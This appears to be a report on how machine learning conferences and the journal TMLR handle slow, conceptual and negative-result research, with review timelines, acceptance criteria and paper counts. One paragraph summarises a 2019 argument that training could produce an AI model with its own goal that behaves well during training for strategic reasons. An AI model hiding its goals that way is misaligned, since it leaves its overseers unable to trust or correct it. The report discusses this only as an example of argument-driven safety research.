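# Publication reforms for slow, conceptual and negative-result work in machine learning

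## How machine learning conferences choose papers and what they leave out

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences use conferences to discuss work that a journal will print later. A machine learning conference paper is usually archival, meaning that it counts as the permanent publication and its authors cannot publish the same work elsewhere. Employers and funders weigh it much as other fields weigh a journal article.

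Two of the largest conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in summer, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), held in December. Each has a main track for ordinary research papers, which reviewers judge mainly on originality, soundness and significance. The main track suits finished work with a new, positive result. Since 2018, and mostly since 2022, organisers have added ways to publish work that it suits less well: a journal without deadlines, tracks for position papers (which argue for a view instead of reporting a result), venues for negative results and replications, a reviewed blog track, a conference on trustworthy machine learning and, in 2026, a journal for AI alignment.

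The new publication routes matter particularly to AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of their work is slow or consists mainly of argument. These routes may have made room for that work, or they may have taken in more of the kinds of papers that conferences already accepted. To tell which, we need to know how the usual conference process affects papers.

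### One paper through the cycle

Suppose a group of researchers finished a paper in January 2026 and submitted it to ICML. The deadline was 28 January, and ICML warned that it would grant no extensions. The researchers uploaded the paper without their names and, under a rule ICML applied that year, nominated one of the group to review other people's submissions.

Chairs can reject a paper for faults such as incorrect formatting or a visible author name, normally before it reaches reviewers. This is called desk rejection, and conferences also use it as a penalty. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers attached to those papers had broken the rules on using language models.

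The remaining papers went to reviewers, who had until 12 March to assess them. According to ICML's reviewer instructions, they scored each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). From 24 March, authors could respond in a three-round exchange (a rebuttal, a follow-up by the reviewer and a final reply from the authors), with each round limited to 5,000 characters. The reviewers then conferred with the area chair, the researcher who runs the review of a batch of papers. Authors learned the outcome on 30 April, 92 days after the submission deadline.

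If the paper was rejected, its authors had six days to revise it for NeurIPS, whose *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May. That is enough time to fix the wording or add a missing comparison, but not to repair a proof or repeat an experiment that took months. They could not have saved time by submitting to both conferences at once, because the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) forbids sending a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it.

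NeurIPS handled the paper slightly differently. Reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June, according to the dates for the Evaluations & Datasets track, which follows the main track's timeline. Area chairs then wrote a first assessment before the authors replied, a step that NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced as a pilot so that authors would know which objections mattered. Under the handbook, if the objections were both deep and correct, the area chair was supposed to tell the authors to submit their revised work elsewhere. Authors could report new results in their reply, but they could not upload a new version, and reviewers kept judging the original submission. Conference chairs have to decide before the meeting opens, so they cannot ask for a major revision and wait for it as a journal editor can.

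NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, 141 days after its deadline. A paper that NeurIPS also rejected can go to ICML 2027, which has a deadline of 22 January (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*). By then the paper will be a year old and two sets of reviewers will have judged it. A third set will have to start from the beginning.

### The scale

ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 24,661 main-track submissions and 6,552 acceptances, a rate of 26.6%. A year earlier, ICML (2025) had accepted 3,260 main-track papers at a rate of 27%, so the number of accepted papers doubled while the acceptance rate hardly changed. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances, a rate of 24.52%. NeurIPS had received 9,467 submissions in 2020.

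That growth affects the quality of judgement. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025, or about 13 papers for each area chair, and it filled more of the area-chair posts with people who had nominated themselves, many of them new to the job. The chairs conceded that recruiting on this scale makes decisions noisier. They also noticed that some reviewers raised a score only to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in the private discussion. ICML has described how noisy scores can lead authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of a lucky draw, which adds to the load.

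All of this probably hurts unusual work more, though not by design. A reviewer who knows the subject can recognise a good paper that breaks the usual pattern, but one who doesn't is likely to rely on the questions in the review form. Lack of space is a poor explanation for what conferences leave out. In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs accepted comfortably fewer main-track papers than their venue could hold, and said that space had played a negligible part compared with scientific merit.

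### Slow, conceptual and negative work

Long-horizon research either takes several years to show results or concerns systems that do not yet exist. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, has worked on a theory of "heuristic arguments", a kind of reasoning looser than proof that might explain why a neural network behaves as it does. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that such reasoning should have, observed that no existing candidate had them all, and posed the search for one as an open problem. When NeurIPS reviewers assess a paper's quality, they must consider the question "Is this a complete piece of work or work in progress?", and a research programme in its early years is still work in progress.

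Researchers working on a long conceptual programme could publish it in pieces, and the rules partly allow this. In its 2026 guidelines for theory papers, NeurIPS counts a new definition or framework as a significant contribution and tells reviewers not to penalise a paper for lacking experiments. But each piece must still stand by itself, and under the NeurIPS handbook the conference may reject both of two overlapping papers if either would make the other too incremental. A programme that has so far produced mostly definitions and failed attempts has little to submit.

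Argument-driven research faces a different obstacle on the ICML review form, which is the soundness criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own, and that such a model might behave well during training for strategic reasons. Nobody had yet built such a system, so the paper had no experiments to report. The soundness question on the form is "Are claims well supported (e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results)?" The "e.g." allows for support by reasoning alone, but the more specific questions that follow concern proofs and experiments, and "weak evaluation" is among the grounds for a score of 2, reject. A reviewer could accept the paper under these criteria, but could also easily justify rejecting it.

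The third kind is the negative result, a finding that a method, hypothesis or earlier claim does not hold. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a neural network, had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into features that a person can read. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler method for detecting harmful intent in users' requests generalised better to unfamiliar data than one using these features. The team moved effort away from the tool and published the finding as an online research update. One of the NeurIPS questions on significance is "Does the submission address a difficult task in a better way than previous work?" The answer here is no, because the team's discovery was that the tool did not do better than a simpler method.

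Both conferences tell reviewers that originality does not require a new method and that insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. Read generously, either form would admit a good negative result, but reviewers may not read it that way. The NeurIPS handbook tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment, to the advantage of mainstream approaches, and reminds them that new approaches cannot match the best existing results at first. This is testimony from organisers rather than a measurement, though they are well placed to know.

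NeurIPS has also tried to fix the problem within its main track. In *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors to label each submission as one of five types. These include "Concept & Feasibility", for highly novel ideas too large for one paper to validate, and "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative finding. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret its criteria differently for each.

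The change helps only some conceptual and negative-result papers. Reviewers of a Concept & Feasibility paper may give weight to conceptual arguments, but the handbook describes the type as an idea "with preliminary results", and both model papers the organisers chose (one on capsule networks, one on stochastic variational inference) contain experiments. An argument like that of Hubinger and colleagues would probably still not qualify. A negative-result paper must offer deeper analysis than a report of a disappointing experiment, and it must contradict a popular belief. The sparse autoencoder finding might meet the second requirement, but a replication by another group would not, because it would surprise nobody, however useful the confirmation. The organisers also require high significance and originality for both types. A modest failure submitted as a negative result therefore faces a higher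 standard than a modest improvement submitted as a General paper.

### What a reform can change

A new venue or track can alter four things, and it need not alter them together.

The first issue is timing, which rolling review addresses by starting review whenever a paper arrives or in frequent cycles. Authors can then submit when the work is ready and revise it for as long as it needs. This removes the six-day rush between ICML and NeurIPS, but it doesn't help a paper that reviewers would reject at any time of year.

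A reform can also change the acceptance criterion. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research requires that the evidence support a paper's claims, but not that the result be important. A reform can also change what kinds of paper are allowed. ICML opened a track for position papers and told reviewers not to comment on whether they agree with the position.

A paper also earns credit for the people who wrote it. A doctoral student who spends a year on a careful replication needs a publication that a hiring committee will recognise. That credit depends partly on the paper's archival status, the name of the venue and the chance to present. Organisers can add credit without changing the review. For example, the NeurIPS (2026) journal track gives papers already accepted by journals a place at the December meeting.

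A reform opens room, in the sense used from here on, if it meets three conditions:

1. It accepts work that main-track criteria would turn away.
2. Such work makes up a real share of what it publishes.
3. That work counts for its authors.

Each condition rules out a different kind of apparent success. A journal that abolished deadlines and then filled up with ordinary methods papers would have made life easier for their authors, but it would fail the second condition. A venue that published many excellent failed replications but that no employer took seriously would fail the third. The first is the hardest to establish, because nobody can know how the main track would have judged a paper that went elsewhere. The best available evidence is the written criteria of the time, which change. After the NeurIPS changes of 2026, some negative results that once needed another venue may no longer need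 one. There is also no natural threshold for "a real share". Two papers in a hundred would be too few and forty would clearly be enough, but anything in between is open to argument.

### The counting rule

Checking the second condition requires counting papers, and the counts mean little unless the same rule applies at every venue. The rule gives each accepted paper one label for kind and one for topic. The kind is argument or conceptual analysis, negative result or replication, explanation or synthesis, or conventional, which means a new method, dataset, benchmark or theorem of a sort that main tracks already accept. The topic is narrow safety (alignment, oversight, dangerous capabilities and loss of control), wide safety (which adds robustness, security, privacy and fairness) or neither. Every report of a count has to include the list of papers used, the date of that list, whether the labels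 are based on titles or abstracts, and the number of unclear papers.

A few titles from the NeurIPS journal track of 2026 show how this works when one has only the title to go on.

| Title | Kind | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| On the Convergence Analysis of Muon | Conventional | Other |
| Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy | Conventional | Wide safety |
| Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits | Conventional | Other |
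| On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs | Unclear | Other |
| Many Circuits, One Mechanism: Input Variation and Evaluation Granularity in Circuit Discovery | Unclear | Unclear |

In the third title, replicability is a mathematical property of an algorithm, so a keyword search could wrongly count the paper as a replication of an earlier study. The fourth title mentions limitations, which might mean an impossibility result (a negative result under the rule) or one theorem among several. The last paper concerns interpretability, which some researchers study to support oversight and others out of curiosity about how networks compute. Its title doesn't show which motive applies or whether the paper overturns an earlier claim. Abstracts resolve many such cases, but not all.

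Even with abstracts, lists of accepted papers leave out papers the venue rejected and papers that were never submitted because their authors expected a rejection. NeurIPS makes rejected papers public only if their authors ask, so the most useful comparison, between submitted and accepted papers, is mostly impossible. Titles and abstracts also usually don't show how long a project took. The rule can therefore count conceptual and negative-result papers tolerably well, but evidence about slow work has to come from elsewhere, such as authors' own accounts or the dates of earlier drafts.

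## Transactions on Machine Learning Research

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is an online journal that takes submissions nearly all year. Its founders were Raia Hadsell of Google DeepMind, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University and Hugo Larochelle, now at the Montreal institute Mila. They announced it at NeurIPS in December 2021 and opened it on 24 March 2022 with their post *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022).

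TMLR's founders thought machine learning had outgrown its conferences. Review software crashed and poster halls overflowed, but the founders took more seriously the complaints that leading conferences were too exclusive, too slow and poor at identifying the most important work. One of TMLR's stated aims is still discussion of topics that mainstream venues may not yet accept but that may be important later. It therefore set out, at least in part, to publish work that would not meet main-track criteria.

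TMLR belongs to the organisation that runs the older Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). JMLR publishes extended papers that build on earlier publications, whereas TMLR is meant for shorter, unpublished work that researchers would usually send to conferences. According to TMLR's *Contact Information*, the organisation is run entirely by volunteers. The journal charges neither authors nor readers.

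### From submission to decision

Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, authors upload an anonymised paper to OpenReview, a website that hosts peer review, and recommend an action editor to run the review and decide on the paper. TMLR assigns an editor within a week. The editor can reject the paper at once if it falls outside the journal's scope, looks unlikely to meet the acceptance criteria or needs expertise that TMLR's reviewers lack. The expertise rule could keep out unusual work that meets the acceptance criteria.

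If the paper passes this check, the editor recruits at least three reviewers and the paper becomes public, still anonymous. Anyone may volunteer to review it, though the editor can decline. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, reviewers have two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. They handle one paper at a time and, by default, six a year. Their reviews don't include a score or recommendation yet, so that they keep an open mind while they talk to the authors. The authors see each review as it arrives, but the other reviewers and the public see the reviews only once all three are in.

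The discussion lasts two to four weeks, and authors can upload as many revised versions as they need, which NeurIPS does not allow. Each reviewer then sends the editor a recommendation, and the editor accepts the paper, accepts it with minor revisions or rejects it. An editor who rejects a paper also states whether they would welcome a substantially revised version.

Authors who resubmit a rejected paper must enter it as a new submission, link it to the old one and describe what they changed. The editor can ask the same reviewers to read it, whereas the next conference would assign new ones. A drawback is that rejected papers stay public on OpenReview. Authors may reveal their names on a rejected paper, but they can then no longer resubmit it.

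These rules suit slow research in some ways. A group can write at any length and circulate drafts as preprints or at non-archival workshops before submitting. But TMLR forbids any reuse of text, figures or results from the authors' archival publications. So a group that has published parts of a long programme at conferences cannot combine them into one TMLR paper and would have to submit to JMLR instead.

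TMLR accepts submissions nearly all year. According to its news announcements, it closed to new submissions from 2 December 2024 to 6 January 2025, and again for almost the same period a year later.

### Target and measured times

TMLR aims to decide about nine weeks (63 days) after submission but does not guarantee it. In *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) reported a median of 97 days for conference-length papers and 113 days for longer ones, compared with 126 days at NeurIPS 2024 and over 200 at JMLR (a 2021 figure). ICML 2026 took 92 days from deadline to decision, slightly less than TMLR's 2024 median for conference-length papers. TMLR's advantage is therefore less its speed than that authors can submit at any time.

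In an outside audit, *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) used OpenReview timestamps to measure how long papers waited for a decision after their third review. The audit covered 4,865 submissions that had at least three reviews and a decision. (Robertson dates the data to February 2025 but the post to February 2026, and the number of papers fits the later date better.) TMLR tells its editors to decide within five weeks of the third review. The median paper waited 45 days, 82.5% waited longer than five weeks, and one in ten waited more than 72 days. The median was 41.5 days in 2022 and has been about 45 or 46 since.

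Subtracting 45 from 97 leaves roughly 52 days before the third review arrives, compared with about 28 under the nine-week target. The estimate is rough because medians do not subtract exactly and the two sources cover different papers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the delay comes from finding reviewers and getting their reviews. Action editors also complained to Cho and colleagues throughout 2024 that responsive reviewers were hard to find.

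Robertson also found that rejection rates were only slightly higher after longer waits. Editors rejected 26.9% of papers that waited 15 to 35 days and 30.5% of those that waited 75 to 100. Robertson concludes that the extra time is pure delay. The figures don't establish this, since a long discussion might improve a paper without changing the decision.

### Evidence and interest

TMLR's editors decide on a paper by answering two questions. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the more important is "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" The other is whether "some individuals in TMLR's audience" would be interested in the findings and whether the paper communicates them clearly. The editorial policies still contain an older wording, which applies the clarity requirement to the evidence instead. TMLR has also added a warning that a paper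 written by current AI systems with little or no human involvement is unlikely to pass.

TMLR deliberately sets a low bar for interest. A reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would care should assume that somebody would. Reviewers must not reject a paper as uninteresting because its method is not novel or because it fails to beat the best score on a benchmark. TMLR avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" in this criterion, and an author only has to make clear that some researchers in the area could learn something from the work.

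TMLR's interest requirement can still exclude some replications. TMLR's example is a class report in which students rerun a published paper's experiments. Although the students learn from the exercise, an editor could reject the report unless it yields a more general lesson. A systematic study of whether the method holds up under other conditions could meet the requirement. TMLR also tells reviewers not to accept papers that merely re-implement an idea somebody has already reproduced. A second group that repeated the sparse autoencoder finding and got the same answer might therefore have trouble publishing in TMLR too, though less than at NeurIPS, where a negative result has to contradict a popular belief.

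TMLR is most distinctive in how it lets authors respond when a claim goes further than the experiments. They can run more experiments or reduce the claim, and TMLR explicitly accepts both. At a conference, a smaller claim is also a less significant one, so an author who reduces it to improve soundness may lose as much on significance, and therefore has a reason to defend the broad version. At TMLR, authors lose little by narrowing the claim, as long as somebody would still be interested in the result.

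### A method that wins on two datasets of six

Suppose a group invents a way to train image classifiers when some training labels are wrong. They test it against the standard method on six datasets, and it does better on two and the same or worse on four. Their abstract claims that the new method improves learning from faulty labels.

An ICML reviewer would probably mark the paper down on soundness, because its general claim rests on mixed results, and on significance, because few people will adopt a method that usually fails to help. The authors could reply that they now claim an advantage on only two datasets, which would answer the first criticism but strengthen the second. The reviewer could easily justify an overall score of 2 (reject).

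A TMLR reviewer should first ask whether the new method's wins on two of the six datasets could be due to chance. If the new method were no better than the old one and each dataset were a coin toss, it would still win on at least two of the six with probability 57/64, or 89%, so two higher averages are almost no evidence that it is better. The authors need to repeat the training several times on each dataset and show that the two gains are larger than the variation between runs.

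Suppose they do this and the gains hold. They rewrite the abstract to report an improvement on two named datasets and none on the other four. They also noticed that those two datasets have the most wrong labels, and would like to claim that the method helps when label errors are frequent. The evidence for this is weak because the datasets differ in many other ways. They can add controlled amounts of label error to one dataset and measure the effect, or present the idea as a conjecture. Either way, the claims match the evidence, and the four failures would interest someone deciding whether to use the method. The editor accepts the paper with minor revisions and checks the new abstract in the final version.

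If the gains had disappeared in the repeated runs, the authors could still have written up the failure as a negative result. Acceptance would then have depended on whether anyone in the field had reason to expect the method to work.

It is less clear how this applies to a paper that consists of argument. Hubinger and colleagues could have made their claim conditional, saying that if training has certain properties, it may produce a model with a goal of its own. The claim would then depend on its assumptions, and the reasoning would be the evidence. But TMLR tells reviewers to reject papers that make bold statements without "empirical or rigorous evidence", and does not specify whether careful reasoning in ordinary language counts as rigorous. The editor and three reviewers must decide, and most of them will be more used to judging experiments and proofs.

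### What TMLR publishes and how it labels it

The journal lists nine kinds of paper it welcomes. Most cover methods, experiments, applications or theory. Reproducibility studies are listed separately, as are surveys that draw new connections, bring out trends or suggest new problems. Surveys longer than 12 pages do not get the normal short review timetable.

TMLR's list of accepted submission types does not include position papers. TMLR does not forbid them by name, but anyone submitting one would have to present it as something else. The nearest entry covers new analytical frameworks, which must advance "theoretical studies of practical learning methods". A conceptual paper about systems that do not yet exist fits that description poorly. It might qualify more easily as a survey if there were enough literature on the subject.

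TMLR does not consider importance when deciding whether to accept a paper, but it does when awarding some of its certifications, which are labels attached to particular papers. The certifications that mark quality include the Featured Certification, for papers that a leading conference would probably have picked for a talk or spotlight, and the Outstanding Certification, which is the equivalent of a best-paper award. TMLR can award an Outstanding Certification a year or more after publication, when a paper's influence is easier to judge. It gave the first one to *A Generalist Agent* in July 2023.

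Other certifications mark a paper's type. The Reproducibility Certification is for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work and that add value, such as new baselines or analysis. The Survey Certification is for exceptionally thorough or insightful surveys. TMLR has no certification for conceptual papers or for negative results as such. A paper receives the Expert Certification because one of its authors is a highly rated TMLR reviewer, not because of its content, so the label can mislead a casual reader.

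Most of these labels existed or were already planned when TMLR launched. The main addition, in October 2025, was a certification that lets authors present suitable TMLR papers at NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A month later TMLR began to accept papers as web pages with interactive figures, which the founders had been considering since 2022.

Certifications help authors only when hiring committees have heard of them. Some authors faced the more basic problem that their universities might not count TMLR papers at all. Cho and colleagues recalled that universities in South America and Europe may recognise only journals listed in databases such as Scopus or Web of Science. Scopus approved TMLR in January 2025, almost three years after the journal opened.

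### Growth and load

Cho and colleagues gave the following figures for TMLR's second and third calendar years.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Submissions a month (approximate) | 100 | 150 |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Action editors | 202 | 418 |
| Median days to decision, short papers | 91 | 97 |
| Acceptance rate, without withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
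| Acceptance rate, with them | 50% | 51% |
| Reproducibility Certifications | 8 | 22 |
| Survey Certifications | 14 | 28 |

TMLR doubled its action editors after nearly running out of them in mid-2024, but the number of reviewers fell slightly while submissions grew by half. The journal's founders, Hadsell and colleagues, calculated in 2022 that their first editors and reviewers could handle 150 submissions a month, and said they would rather pause submissions than raise quotas or let reviews run late.

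At the current default quota of six reviews a year each, the 2,026 reviewers TMLR had in 2024 could have covered about 4,050 papers a year, or some 340 a month, with three reviews per paper. TMLR was receiving less than half that number, and editors were already struggling. Many reviewers must therefore have been reviewing less than the quota or answering late.

The load has since risen far beyond this. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) reported in June that TMLR had gone from 500 submissions roughly every 60 days to 500 every 19 days. The newer rate is about 800 a month, five times the 2024 rate and more than twice what the reviewers of 2024 could have handled in theory. The figure is second-hand and may reflect a short surge, but TMLR could absorb such a load only by rejecting many more papers without review,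 finding thousands of new reviewers or limiting how many papers each author submits. Jessica also reported that TMLR had just announced such limits.

Journals in this position may also turn to AI tools to screen papers. Jessica accepts that such tools can catch fake citations or missing code, but argues that authors will neglect theory and exploratory work if the tools reward only a fixed set of signs of rigour. TMLR seems particularly exposed to this risk because "Are the claims supported?" is easier to turn into a checklist than "Is this important?", and the checklist would suit experiments better than arguments.

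### Whether acceptance means enough

A common worry is that acceptance becomes a weak signal when a journal judges only correctness. TMLR accepted 69% of the papers it decided on in 2024, while NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its main-track submissions in 2025. Someone comparing two applicants by where they published would reasonably give more weight to the NeurIPS paper.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. TMLR's acceptance rate falls to 51% once withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are included. Authors also choose where to send each paper, so the two venues do not receive the same mix. Some TMLR papers are accepted because their authors fixed them during the discussion, whereas a conference would have rejected some of these and received improved versions six months later. Conference decisions are also noisy, as the NeurIPS chairs concede. At TMLR, a sceptical employer can read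 the reviewers' objections.

Certifications help only a few authors, though supporters can say that they identify the best papers. Cho and colleagues counted 33 Featured Certifications in 2023, up from 22 in 2022, but the surrounding figures suggest that they meant 2024 and 2023. On either reading, at least nine papers in ten did not receive one. A Featured paper must also make a significant and novel contribution, which is close to the standard for a conference paper. A modest negative result can therefore get into TMLR on its merits but is unlikely to earn the certification that would impress a committee.

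The objection is right that TMLR acceptance doesn't show a paper is important. It was never meant to, and a paper without a certification has to earn its reputation in some other way. But acceptance may be at least as good a sign that a paper's claims are sound as acceptance at a conference, because three reviewers each have only one paper to review and there is time for revision. Nobody seems to have tested this, for instance by comparing how often TMLR and conference papers fail to replicate.

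### Pressure to publish without deadlines

Another objection is that researchers publish too much because long lists of papers help their careers, and that abolishing deadlines doesn't change this incentive. Hadsell and colleagues, who founded TMLR, warned at its launch that they would watch authors with many submissions and might have to limit them individually. Four years later, TMLR apparently imposed a limit.

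ACL Rolling Review, a second rolling system, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology, has had similar trouble. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 10,518 in the January cycle to 17,087 in May, while the number of qualified area chairs rose from 1,415 to 1,424.

Venues with deadlines also report the flood of submissions, so rolling review should not be blamed for it. ICML has tightened its rules against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers that are small variations on one theme, and says generative AI has made the problem worse. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers. For 2027, it allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review.

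Rolling review removes the penalty for missing a deadline, which helps researchers who already want to take their time but not a doctoral student who needs three papers by graduation. Limits on submissions per author may do more for slow research than removing deadlines, because they restrict people who submit often and barely affect someone who submits one paper every two years. They would also leave more reviewers available for that person's paper.

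### A sample of accepted papers

TMLR sends a weekly email listing newly accepted papers with their abstracts. The sample is the first 15 papers in the 7 September email (TMLR, 2025) and the first 17 in the 5 October email (TMLR, 2025). These 32 papers are less than half of an average month's output in 2024. The labels apply the counting rule to titles and abstracts. The kind of paper was unclear in four cases, and the topic was unclear in three others.

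| Kind | Narrow safety | Other wide safety | Neither | Topic unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or conceptual analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative result or replication | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation or synthesis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional | 1 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 27 |
| Kind unclear | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 7 | 21 | 3 | 32 |

The one replication is a good example of what TMLR makes possible. It tested five claims from the original paper on B2T, a tool that looks for visual biases in image classifiers. It confirmed three, partly confirmed a fourth and rejected the fifth. A main-track reviewer looking for a new and better method would have found little to reward in it.

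Three of the four papers with an unclear kind compare existing methods without proposing a new one. One tests attacks that reveal whether a record was in a model's training data, and finds that no single attack captures every privacy risk. The fourth paper shows that a standard way of running brain-inspired networks causes problems, then proposes a fix. Counting all four as negative results would raise the share of negative results and replications from 3% to 16%, so that share depends heavily on how the rule treats comparisons.

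Only one paper was classified as narrow safety, and that classification is generous. The paper reduces the number of human judgements needed to train a language model on people's preferences, which is alignment in the usual technical sense, but the aim is to save money. The wide-safety papers mostly concern privacy and resistance to deliberate attack, subjects that main tracks have long accepted.

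None of the 32 papers is an argument. If the sample were random and more than about 9% of TMLR's papers were arguments, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. Arguments could still make up a few per cent of what TMLR publishes, but they are very unlikely to make up a fifth.

The certifications provide a check on the share of replications and surveys over a whole year. In 2024, 2.4% of published papers (22) received Reproducibility Certifications and 3.1% (28) received Survey Certifications. These counts are imperfect because plain replications and ordinary surveys may go without a certification, and because some certified papers may not be plain replications. In September 2025, for example, TMLR gave a Reproducibility Certification to *DRDT3*, whose title describes a new model. Still, 2.4% is close to 2%, which would be too small to call a real share.

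The table probably understates how many TMLR papers a main track would have rejected. The rule counts a paper as conventional even if its method wins on only two of six datasets, although a main track would most likely have rejected it. Some of the 27 conventional papers may be of this kind, but their abstracts do not show which.

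## Journal papers at conferences and ACL Rolling Review

Authors can publish in TMLR without going to a conference, but many still want to go. A poster session puts a paper in front of people who were not looking for it and lets them question its authors. Doctoral students also meet future employers at conferences. Universities often pay for travel only if the researcher is presenting. Authors may also worry that a hiring committee will look first for conference names.

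TMLR has tried to find an audience online. In July 2023 it launched a website for video talks, the TMLR Infinite Conference. But at the end of 2024 the X account that posts its new publications had only about 3,700 followers, according to Cho and colleagues. Papers can get far more attention at the large conferences, which have set aside some poster space for journal papers since 2022.

### How TMLR papers reach conferences

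The idea came from computational linguistics, where researchers can present their papers from the field's main journal at its conferences. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML copied the arrangement in a joint Journal-to-Conference Track. *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* (Naila, 2022), written on behalf of the track's oversight committee, invited researchers with JMLR papers to apply, as an experiment covering one round of the three conferences.

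Conferences admitted TMLR papers more gradually. ICLR (2023) invited authors whose TMLR papers had a Featured or Outstanding Certification to present posters at its 2024 meeting. For 2025, ICLR also considered papers without either certification, using action editors' recommendations, reviews and reviewers' scores. It expected to invite about 100 papers, and Cho and colleagues reported that 75 were selected. On 21 October 2025, TMLR announced a Journal-to-Conference (J2C) Certification and entered the joint track.

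When reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, they also tell the action editor whether they recommend it for the joint track. TMLR bases the joint-track certification on their answers and the editor's. It requires an editor-in-chief to approve a Featured Certification but mentions no such step for the joint-track certification.

According to ICLR's page on the joint track, a TMLR paper is eligible for a slot if it has a J2C, Featured or Outstanding Certification, its contributions have not already been published at a conference, and it has not been presented through the track before. Each conference accepts every eligible request until its 150 places are full, without reviewing the papers again. Accepted papers usually get a poster. They do not appear in the conference proceedings, so the TMLR version remains the only archival one.

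Authors face deadlines again at this stage. For 2026 they had to apply by 25 January for ICLR, 3 May for ICML or 26 September for NeurIPS, with no extensions. The track currently takes papers published since 1 January 2025, and that cut-off moves forward a year every January. A paper published in December 2025 is therefore eligible only for the 2026 conferences, while one published a few weeks later is also eligible for those in 2027. This is awkward for work whose importance emerges slowly, because an Outstanding Certification that TMLR awards long after publication may come too late for the authors to present the paper.

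### How selective the certification is

Acceptance at TMLR does not depend on a paper's importance. For the J2C Certification, TMLR asks whether the work would be "appropriate" for the joint track but gives no criteria for this. Under its reviewer guidelines, however, certifications in general leave room for "more speculative/editorial judgement on the significance and potential for impact" of accepted papers.

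A reviewer deciding whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS will probably ask whether NeurIPS would have accepted it. Many of the action editors are used to making that judgement, because TMLR recruited them in 2024 from NeurIPS area chairs and senior area chairs who had published in TMLR, as Cho and colleagues explained. In the earlier example of a method that beat the standard one on two of six datasets, TMLR could accept the paper once its authors had narrowed their claim, but the reviewers would have little reason to recommend it for a conference.

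Two rough calculations suggest that about one TMLR paper in 20 qualifies. The 75 papers selected for ICLR 2025 came mostly from the 1,458 published in 2023 and 2024, a share of about 5%. The newest part of TMLR's *Accepted papers* lists about 110 papers from August 2026, of which five have a J2C Certification and one has a Featured Certification. That is also about 5%, though TMLR may certify more of them later.

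Since TMLR accepts about half of its submissions, only about one submission in 40 earns a conference slot, compared with about one in four for the NeurIPS main track. The two groups of submissions differ too much for a fair comparison, but researchers with ordinary conference papers would gain nothing by using TMLR as an easier way into NeurIPS.

Surveys and replications can earn their own certifications, but these do not make a paper eligible for the joint track. Even a survey that reviewers judge exceptionally thorough gains no right to be presented that way. Five of the August papers had a Survey or Reproducibility Certification, and none of the five also had a J2C Certification, though with so few papers this could easily be chance.

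### The NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track

NeurIPS accepted 88 journal papers for its December 2026 meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, up from 34 a year earlier. The increase came from TMLR papers, which rose from none to 64. JMLR papers rose from 14 to 16, and Annals of Statistics papers fell from 20 to 8.

The 80 papers from TMLR and JMLR would have fitted within the joint track's limit of 150. If the organisers applied that limit, lack of space did not keep out any eligible paper. The number of certifications and how many authors applied mattered more. The TMLR papers amounted to only about 1% of the number that NeurIPS accepted to its main track in 2025.

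The table applies the counting rule to all 64 TMLR titles in NeurIPS's undated 2026 announcement. The labels are based only on titles, so the kind of paper is unclear in 12 cases and the topic in seven, including two papers where both are unclear.

| Kind | Narrow safety | Other wide safety | Neither | Topic unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or conceptual analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
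| Negative result or replication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation or synthesis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional | 0 | 6 | 41 | 5 | 52 |
| Kind unclear | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 0 | 7 | 50 | 7 | 64 |

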